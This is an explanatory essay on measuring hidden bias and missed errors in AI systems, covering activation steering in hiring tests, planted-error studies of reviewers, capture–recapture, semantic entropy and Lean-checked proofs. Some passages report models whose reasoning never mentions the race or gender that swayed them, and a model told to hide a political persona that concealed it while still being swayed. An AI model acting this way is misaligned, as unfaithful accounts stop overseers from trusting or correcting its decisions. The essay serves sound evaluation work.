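Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that telling a model not to discriminate removed racial and gender bias only when the prompt was simple. Earlier researchers had found that such an instruction was enough. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés under different names, along with one of four instructions against bias, and asked whether to interview each candidate. With little other context, the racial gap in interview recommendations was close to zero.

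The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, a smaller open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Some gaps in other tests reached 12 points. The models also favoured women, usually by less. The gaps stayed about as large after the researchers removed phrases praising diversity from Meta's description.

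The gap in the Meta test disappeared when the three commercial models wrote a chain of thought first. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (The researchers used an older version of Claude here, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) So a company that tests its hiring prompt and finds no bias can't assume it would get the same result after someone edits the prompt.

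Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either as a factor. Even without names on the résumés, models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over members of groups from Georgetown or Emory.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' activations. They found a direction for race by taking the difference between the average activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, much as Bertolazzi and colleagues did for "valid" and "invalid". They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

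v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the position of v along it, and b is the midpoint. If texts about one group have an average position of 2 and texts about the other average 4, b is 3. A candidate at 3.8 moves to 3, and so does one at 2.1. The two candidates no longer differ along the direction for race, and the parts of their activations at right angles to it stay the same.

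The correction reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked for the college affiliations, which suggests that the models had been responding to race and not only to the colleges' reputations. To check for side effects, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
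| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss for Gemma 3 12B is large enough that a company might prefer to use another model. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which customers of commercial models don't normally have. Someone has to know about a bias before they can look for its direction, so this correction can follow a search like that of Arcuschin and colleagues but can't replace it. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with White candidates and men with women. Their prompts were more realistic than earlier ones but still simpler than a real hiring process, because they usually left out a detailed job description.

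### When a model refuses or denies

A well-trained model asked directly whether men make better managers than women will probably refuse to choose or say that gender doesn't matter, so this much easier test can miss a bias. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many fairness tests wrongly count such refusals as fair answers. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gives a stereotyped answer to 8 of the other 10. A test that treats refusals as fair would score the model at 92%, even though 80% of its actual answers were stereotyped.

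Himelstein and colleagues altered several models' activations so that they refused less often, and found unfair preferences that the refusals had hidden. An altered model may not behave exactly like the original, so this doesn't prove that the same preferences affect the original's ordinary decisions. But a model's refusal to answer a question about managers in general is also poor evidence of how it will treat a particular applicant, because a hiring tool has to recommend someone and the prompt may indicate gender only through a name.

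A model's denial that it is biased isn't much better evidence. Bai and colleagues (2025), cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, adapted a psychological test of implicit associations for language models. Models that seemed unbiased when asked directly still made stereotyped associations about race, gender, religion and health. People can have the same problem, like the students who insisted they were less biased than their classmates.

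Looking for prejudiced remarks in a model's reasoning is also an unreliable way to find biased answers. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave five open models questions designed to elicit stereotypes. In one type, two people from different groups visit a restaurant that later blows up, and the model has to identify who was responsible. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. Bias in the models' reasoning was only moderately correlated with bias in their answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6. Giving the models unbiased reasoning to start from did make their answers less biased, so the reasoning still had some influence. The study used another language model to classify which reasoning was biased, so classification errors may explain some of the mismatch.

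A prompt can also make a model hide what influenced its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5, an old model, to answer political questions as a Republican, and it mentioned this identity in 18% of its answers. When they also told it to keep this secret, it never mentioned the identity, but the instruction to answer as a Republican still raised the share of statements it agreed with by 23 percentage points.

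## Measuring what reviewers miss with planted errors

When a reviewer reports no errors, either the document had none or the reviewer missed them. Researchers can tell these cases apart by planting known errors in the material and counting how many the reviewer reports. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment were planted errors.

Suppose an editor plants ten errors in a long report. A reviewer finds six of them, along with 12 errors that the authors made. The reviewer has found 60% of the planted errors. If the reviewer is equally good at finding the authors' errors, those 12 are about 60% of the errors the authors made, so the authors made about 20 and about eight remain.

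This estimate is very rough, because finding six of only ten planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%. The authors' errors may also be harder to find than the ones the editor planted, in which case more than eight remain. The editor also needs to test the reviewer on sound work to measure false alarms.

### Human and AI reviewers of medical papers

Medical journals provide the best-known human baseline. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that had already passed review and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded mentioned an average of two. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

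In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) took three papers about clinical trials and put nine major and five minor errors in each. Their 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, and those who went on to the second and third found 2.71 and 3.0. They were best at noticing a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others.

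In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint that repeated the 2008 test with 15 language models. The human reviewers had found 27% of the planted errors, and the models found between 53% and 96%, according to Geekweek's Polish news report *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*. The team also tested the models on a second set of papers, in case they had memorised the old ones. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article in the Russian science magazine N + 1, reports that these were randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error.

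Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Geekweek reports that it detected 96% of errors overall and 99% in the newer papers, while Гоменюк reports that it detected 99% of serious errors. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain these results if the best model did at least as well on papers from 2026. But two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, decided which errors each review had found, which could have helped Opus 5.5 if they favoured reviews from related models. The human reviewers, unlike the models, were also working in 2008, and didn't know that the papers contained planted errors.

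Neither news report gives a false alarm rate, and other research shows why one is needed. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four models to review 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 75.6% recommended major revision or rejection, even though every article had passed its journal's own review. One model did so for every article, so an editor could not use its recommendations to tell good articles from bad ones. After Hamroun added one flaw to each article, the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. These rates are much lower than Opus 5.5's, possibly because each flaw was specific to the article's field.

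Editors can also compare human and AI reviews by rating their quality, but this gives inconsistent results. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites one comparison in which human reviews for a medical journal made more substantive points than ChatGPT's, and another in which two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. A good rating also doesn't prove that a reviewer found the errors, because the editors may have missed them too.

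### Detection by severity

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types and three levels of severity:

| | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Numbers** | A second decimal differs between the abstract and the main text | Two digits swapped | Percentages that add up to more than 100 |
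| **Mathematics** | Wrong sign on a minor term | Wrong operator | Units that make no sense |
| **Citations** | A cited value is slightly off | A method credited to the wrong source | A cited paper's conclusion reversed |
| **General** | A typo | Methods and results don't match | The abstract contradicts the main text |

The researchers made four copies of each paper. They left one unchanged and planted one error of each type in each of the other three, so that every combination of type and severity appeared once across the three copies. One paper was an exception because it had too few equations for the mathematical errors. The researchers then used a panel of three language models to judge whether each review had identified each error.

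Twelve AI reviewers took part. Some used only a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, and others used detailed instructions of up to 978 lines. They included Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, and Skepthical, the researchers' own system. Skepthical combines models from three companies, and always runs its calculations as code and reads the cited papers.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
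|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% |
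| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| PaperAudit-Bench | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Nearly every capable reviewer caught more errors as severity increased. In the astrophysics column, the top three reviewers caught 57–73% of the subtle errors, while the bottom two caught fewer than 5% of the blatant ones.

An error that counts as "blatant" in this study can still be plausible. If a paper reverses the conclusion of an article it cites, the mistake is obvious only to people who have read that article. A typo counts as "subtle" because it does little damage, not because it is believable.

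Two other experiments come closer to measuring plausibility itself. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), researchers ran automatic checks on an artificial dataset of materials measurements with planted errors. Errors in units or scale tend to produce absurd numbers, and the checks caught all of them. They caught only 57% of misread digits and 55% of values taken from a similar material, errors that can leave a reasonable number. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on 145 planted errors. One model caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, but neither ever noticed a reversed trend, which reads just as well as the correct one.

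### Where retrieval and code helped

Reading the cited papers helped most in astrophysics. Skepthical caught 46.7% of the citation errors there, and no other reviewer caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, it caught 53.3%, while three reviewers that didn't have to look anything up caught 58–60%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had enough built-in knowledge of the machine learning literature to recognise many of the errors.

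Running code helped the AI reviewers find errors in calculations. Given the same detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers when it ran in Claude Code and 79% when it ran alone. For mathematical errors, the figures were 71% and 55%. Running code had no clear benefit for the machine learning papers, which contained fewer calculations to check.

These tools helped only when the reviewer used them. With the detailed prompt, Claude Code wrote 21 substantial Python scripts while reviewing the astrophysics papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it wrote none and caught fewer errors than the same model without tools. Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper in the astrophysics runs, although it could have. A company that buys a reviewing agent should therefore check which of its tools the agent actually uses.

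Skepthical's overall lead is less impressive than it looks. When the researchers shortened the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 alone caught 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, 1.7 percentage points behind Skepthical.

### False alarms on clean papers

Zubeldia and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of a reviewer's criticisms of clean papers that are clearly wrong, whereas the false alarm rate used so far is a share of correct items. Every reviewer except the two weakest systems had a false-positive rate below 9% in astrophysics, and six of the nine were below 10% in machine learning. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning.

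Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable than others. Among the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical criticisms were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. An author who gets an AI review therefore has more reason to trust a comment that the abstract contradicts the results than a comment that an equation is wrong.

The share of criticisms that are wrong can also rise while a reviewer makes fewer mistakes. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 made 131 criticisms of the clean machine learning papers, and 12 were wrong (9%). With the detailed prompt, it made 69, and 9 were wrong (13%).

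### The errors that every system missed

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The reviewers were general-purpose models and two commercial services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
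| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

The systems that caught the most errors also tended to make the most comments. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors and made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Nobody checked whether the other comments were correct, so we can't tell from the table whether GPT-5.5 was better at recognising errors or just had a lower threshold for commenting, as Ben did compared with Anna in the invented example.

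Together, the systems caught 93 errors, far more than any one of them caught alone. Running the same model three times didn't reveal additional errors, so a different model is a much better second reviewer than another run of the same one.

The seven missed errors were all omissions, which Litvak made by deleting something instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, he deleted the statement about preregistration (publicly recording a study's plan before collecting the data) and the assurance that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. No system pointed out this gap, although without these statements a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the ones that worked.

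A missing statement is hard to notice because everything that remains may be true and consistent. A reviewer can check a wrong number against a table, but to find an omission they need to know what a paper of this kind should contain and check that it's all there. Many papers leave out details for good reasons, so even a reviewer who notices a gap may assume that it doesn't matter.

Models struggle to identify what is missing from a shortened document even when they also have the original, according to *AbsenceBench* (2025), which Litvak cites. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models caught 40–50% of planted factual errors but only 13–20% of "MISS" errors, which are apparently omissions.

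The models found Litvak's first set of errors too easily, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting text. He ran the models between March and June 2026, and neither he nor Zubeldia and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. Those two models did well on the medical papers, so current models would probably catch more of the errors in both studies, but it isn't known whether they would notice the seven omissions.

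### Estimating how many errors nobody found

An organisation can't plant errors in everything it produces, but it can estimate how many errors its reviewers missed from how much their findings overlap. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

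Suppose two reviewers check a document separately. Anna finds 30 errors and Ben finds 24, with 18 in common. Anna therefore found 18 of Ben's 24 errors, or 75%. If she also found 75% of all the errors in the document, her 30 are 75% of the total:

Estimated total = 30 ÷ (18/24) = (30 × 24) ÷ 18 = 40

Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so the estimate is that both missed four.

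The calculation assumes that Anna is as likely to find an error that Ben missed as one that he found. Plausible errors violate this assumption. Suppose the document contains another 20 errors that neither reviewer can see because the errors are based on a belief they share. The true total is then 60 and 24 errors remain, but the reviewers' findings are the same, so the estimate of remaining errors is still four.

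The estimate can be badly wrong even when the reviewers don't share a belief. Suppose the office from earlier has two reviewers, each as good as the original one, who miss errors independently of each other within each type of error.

| | Obvious | Plausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors in the outputs** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Found by each reviewer** | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| **Found by both** | 48.6 | 2.5 | 51.1 |
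| **Missed by both** | 0.6 | 22.5 | 23.1 |

The estimated total is 64 × 64 ÷ 51.1, or about 80. Since the two reviewers found about 77 different errors, the office would conclude that three remain, when 23 do. The obvious errors cause most of the overlap, which makes the reviewers look better than they are at finding the rest.

More generally, let p be the chance that either reviewer finds a particular error. Then the estimate is about

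True total × (average p)² ÷ average of p²

The estimate is too low whenever some errors are harder to find than others, because the average of the squares is then larger than the square of the average. It can be too high if the reviewers look for different things. For example, a statistician and an ethicist might have almost no findings in common, even if each had found nearly every error in their own field.

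The estimate is least reliable when the reviews are repeated runs of one model. If two runs of GPT-5.5 found the same 71 of Litvak's errors, the estimated total would be 71 × 71 ÷ 71 = 71, which leaves out the 29 errors that both runs missed.

Using different models is better, but they still have a lot in common. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. The AI reviewers may have agreed because they found the same important problems or because they overlooked the same ones. Capture–recapture can't distinguish these explanations, so an estimate based on two models is best treated as a minimum.

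### Are planted errors easier to find than real ones?

In one direct comparison, planted errors were much easier to catch than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) evaluates a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers that seem unreliable. The researchers planted eight types of error in correct answers, 60 of each. Four of the system's checks follow fixed rules, and they stopped every planted error of the types they were designed for. Checks by a language model stopped 70–90% of the planted errors of the other types. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself.

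The planted errors came from the same list as the checks, so the researchers were testing for mistakes they had already thought of. The system also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the unaltered answers, so it would have stopped some of the planted errors anyway. The 43.7% of planted errors it withheld is not much higher than that.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, found a similar gap in peer review. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers, and every system they tested did worse on real mistakes from withdrawn papers than on the planted ones. The planted contradictions may have stood out. People who read 50 of them judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

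Planted errors can also leave superficial clues. The errors in *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test based on medical physics calculations, often consist of leaving out a factor, which makes the worksheet shorter. A rule that flags unusually short worksheets would catch 38% of the planted errors, and 79% in one category, while flagging at most 2% of the correct worksheets in any category. There is no sign that the models used this clue, but training a model on such worksheets might teach it to judge by length instead of checking the physics.

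Researchers can make planted errors harder to spot by choosing them carefully. For *SciReview*, experts insert conceptual errors that seem plausible in context and exclude trivial ones. Planted errors can even be more plausible than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of a model's faulty programs for students' work and rated their errors as more plausible than the students' own. The model mostly made one clean logical mistake per program, while the students' mistakes were messier and more varied. So each planted error may look natural even if the set doesn't resemble the mistakes people really make.

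Even planting the right types of error may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models on planted multiplication mistakes to try to teach them to correct their own. The planted mistakes included nearly all the kinds the models made naturally, but the training still failed.

Reviewers also check more thoroughly when they expect errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the prompt gave the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt understated that rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. If people react similarly, those who know they are in a planted-error study will check more thoroughly than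 they do at work, where most documents have few errors.

Planted-error studies are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or finding types of error they miss, than for predicting how many real errors they will catch. Even the comparisons may not hold for real errors if one reviewer is especially good at spotting clumsy edits.

### How scoring mistakes create results

In large studies, a separate language model usually judges whether a reviewer's comment describes the planted error. Teo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, which almost never credited reviewers with finding an error in an unaltered paper. But on one system's reviews, it recognised only 86.8% of the correct detections. At that rate, a reviewer who caught 80% of the errors would score about 69%.

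Other scoring rules can also make a reviewer look worse. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts any finding that doesn't match a planted error as a false positive, so a reviewer loses points for finding a real defect that was already there. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system mentioned 27% of the planted errors in its reviews. Its working notes mentioned some of the others, but it left them out of the reviews.

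Marks are even harder to interpret than comments. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted seven errors, one at a time, in a project that AI graders had given 95%. Removing an adjustment lowered the average mark only to 90%, even though the written report still described the adjustment. Only replacing the project's earthquake data with random numbers lowered the mark substantially. The marks alone don't show whether the graders missed the other errors or thought them minor.

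A scoring mistake can also make a method look better than it is. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared several ways of using AI to find planted defects in code. The original hand scoring had counted findings in four reviews that were empty. After Kwon rebuilt the scoring and measured everything again, a method that looked at the code twice found the defect in 22 of 24 attempts, compared with 14 of 24 for a method that looked once. A standard test gave p = 0.017, which would normally count as significant.

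But the 24 attempts were three runs on each of eight pieces of code. A method usually found a given defect in all three runs or in none, so the extra runs added little information. When Kwon treated the eight pieces of code as the unit of comparison, p rose to 0.0625, and for a second result it rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Looking twice may still help, but eight cases were too few to tell.

More data doesn't help if the fault is in the test material. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of AI-written answers in which a length limit had silently cut off one model's text. The truncated answers looked like short ones and created a false effect. The researchers collected larger samples, replicated the result, found a mechanism that seemed to explain it and ran a controlled experiment. Each step made the effect more convincing, because none involved checking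 whether the answers were complete.

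## Checks that do not depend on how an answer reads

Fluent writing can mislead anyone who judges an answer by reading it. Some checks avoid this problem by comparing the answer with something else, such as other answers to the same question, the result of running the code, or a solution worked out separately. Each check still misses some plausible errors.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Plausible errors that survive |
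|---|---|---|---|
| **Asking again** | The same question several times, or several linked questions | How much the answers disagree | A mistake the model makes every time |
| **Running or proving** | Code with tests, or a formal statement with its proof | Pass or fail | A test or statement that misses what somebody meant |
| **Comparing with an answer key** | An answer and a reference solution | Match or mismatch | A mistake that the key shares |

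### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The answers tend to vary when a model is guessing and stay the same when it has learned an answer, whether or not that answer is true.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement:

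1. They asked a model the same question several times.
2. Another model grouped the answers by meaning. Two answers belonged to the same group if each implied the other.
3. They calculated how widely the answers were spread over the groups.

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in a group, and

Semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of p × log₂ p)

With ten answers, this is 0 if they all mean the same thing and 3.32 if they all mean something different.

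Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a small town's bridge opened and ten times who designed it. Ruth Adler designed it, but nearly every website credits her employer, Thomas Hale.

| | Opening year (correct answer: 1931) | Designer (correct answer: Adler) |
|---|---|---|
| **The ten answers** | 1928 three times; 1931 and 1934 twice each; 1926, 1937 and 1940 once each | Hale ten times, in ten different wordings |
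| **Wrong answers** | 8 | 10 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 2.45 | 0 |

The high entropy is a good reason to look up the year. Nothing prompts anyone to look up the designer, although the model is wrong about it every time. Taking the most common answer doesn't help with either question, since it gives 1928 and Hale. (If each wording counted as a separate answer, the ten sentences about Hale would have the maximum entropy, even though they all name the same man.)

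Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on models that are now old. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a similar measure that ignored meaning. They said the method doesn't cover mistakes a model makes consistently. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), by some of the same researchers, estimates the measure from a model's activations during a single answer. This avoids asking the question ten times, but it doesn't cover consistent mistakes either.

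The car-wash test has examples of both patterns. Asking again showed that six models that had correctly answered "drive" on their first attempt did not do so consistently. But most of the Claude models answered "walk" every time, so repeating the question made their wrong answer look more certain.

The method also has false alarms. If you ask for the name of a French river, ten different answers can all be correct.

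### Asking linked questions

A consistency test involves asking a model different questions whose answers constrain each other. Suppose a model puts the chance that a bill becomes law this year at 70%, and in a separate conversation puts the chance that it doesn't at 45%. These should add up to 100% but add up to 115%, so we know the model has made a mistake before we know what happens to the bill. At least one estimate must be wrong by 7.5 points or more, because two smaller errors couldn't add up to 15.

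In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models for consistency on tasks where the right answer is unknown or hard to establish. A chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record. Denying bail before the change and granting it afterwards might each have looked reasonable alone, but no sensible policy would do both.

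A looser kind of consistency test uses several similar problems. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four. One question shows a photograph and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt. But they were consistently right across repeated attempts and related questions in only 85.8% of families on average.

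That drop is roughly what random errors would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The five models also got at least one answer right in every family, so none of them always failed a whole type of problem. This supports asking again as a check, although a model could still fail one question in a family every time. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception, so the result may not apply to questions about law or history.

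Passing a consistency test is weak evidence that an answer is right. A model that gave a bill a 90% chance of becoming law and a 10% chance of not becoming law would pass even if the true chance of each were 50%. A failed test doesn't identify which answer is wrong.

### Running the code

People can test code by running it, and the result doesn't depend on how tidy the code looks. A typical test gives the code an input and compares the result with the expected output. Each test covers only a case that somebody thought of, which is how the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment submitted code that passed every automatic check but still mishandled refunds.

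Programmers can cover more cases by testing a rule instead of an example. A charge followed by an equal refund should leave a member's bill unchanged, whatever the amounts. A program can check this on thousands of random bills without anyone working out the correct totals. This test would have caught the refund defect almost immediately, but someone still has to think of the rule.

A test can also be wrong in the same way as the code. Suppose a shop manager asks for free delivery on orders over £50, meaning £50 after discounts. A coding agent takes it to mean before discounts, and writes both the code and 30 tests on that basis. All 30 tests pass, but a customer who pays £45 after a discount gets free delivery. A single example from the manager might reveal the mistake, but more tests from the same agent wouldn't.

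### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics that includes a proof checker. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem as a formal statement, then writes a proof. A small core program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, however convincing the rest is.

Checking a proof in Lean catches steps that experts skip because they seem obvious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a well-known proof about randomised algorithms that relies on nᵏ ÷ 2ⁿ being less than 1, where n is the length of the input and k is a constant. That is true for long inputs, but if k is 3, it is false when n is 9 (729 ÷ 512) and true from n = 10 (1,000 ÷ 1,024) onwards. The gap is harmless because mathematicians can deal with short inputs separately,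 but Lean doesn't accept the proof until somebody does.

Bad writing does not affect a Lean check either. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Shtetl-Optimized* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without AI help. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but a referee who judged proofs by their clarity would have rejected it.

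On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both released AI-written refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with Lean versions. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked whether OpenAI's Lean statement matched the company's announcement. The statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the one in OpenAI's paper. Either limit is enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), because any algorithm that takes less than exponential time refutes it. But Lean did not check the stronger limit, which depends on the paper's written proof, and a reader could easily assume that it had.

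Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. The headline makes the check sound weaker than it was, because Lean doesn't rely on a model's output to determine whether a step follows. The comparison is the weak point, because if a model misreads the printed theorem when it writes the Lean version, another copy of the same model may misread it in the same way.

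A correct theorem can also leave people with a false belief. Someone who hears that 3-SAT no longer needs exponential time might expect scheduling software to get faster. Szeider calculated that the OpenAI algorithm behind the paper's main result tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm would try every possibility on any input that fits on a real computer.

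### When the formal statement is wrong

Some mistakes in a formal statement become apparent without a deliberate search. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that both came with formal versions. The theorem is about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On larger grids, the determinant takes a manageable number of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the permanent takes more than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

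If the person or model writing the formal statement had mistakenly left the minus signs in, the statement would have contained the same false claim about the determinant, and Lean would have rejected every attempted proof.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a similar example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean omits the condition that the numbers be positive. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody can prove it, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

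Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If the formal statement covered only numbers below ten, Lean would accept a fairly simple proof, and the file could still carry the name "Fermat's Last Theorem". Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this sort of mismatch, rather than bugs in Lean, the real issue with Lean-verified proofs.

The mismatch can mislead people even when nobody hides it. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for roughly 290 theorems. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. A reader who assumed that each Lean file proved its paper's main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight.

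Reading the statement sometimes takes a lot of work. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and the statement depends on definitions that fill about 5,600 lines of code. Xena argues that the best evidence for those definitions is that Axiom's proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is sensible, but it would not catch a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

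A Lean proof may also differ from the printed proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that checking a model's Lean translation doesn't guarantee that the ordinary-language version is correct. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to a student who learns the method from the printed version or a mathematician who wants to adapt one of its steps.

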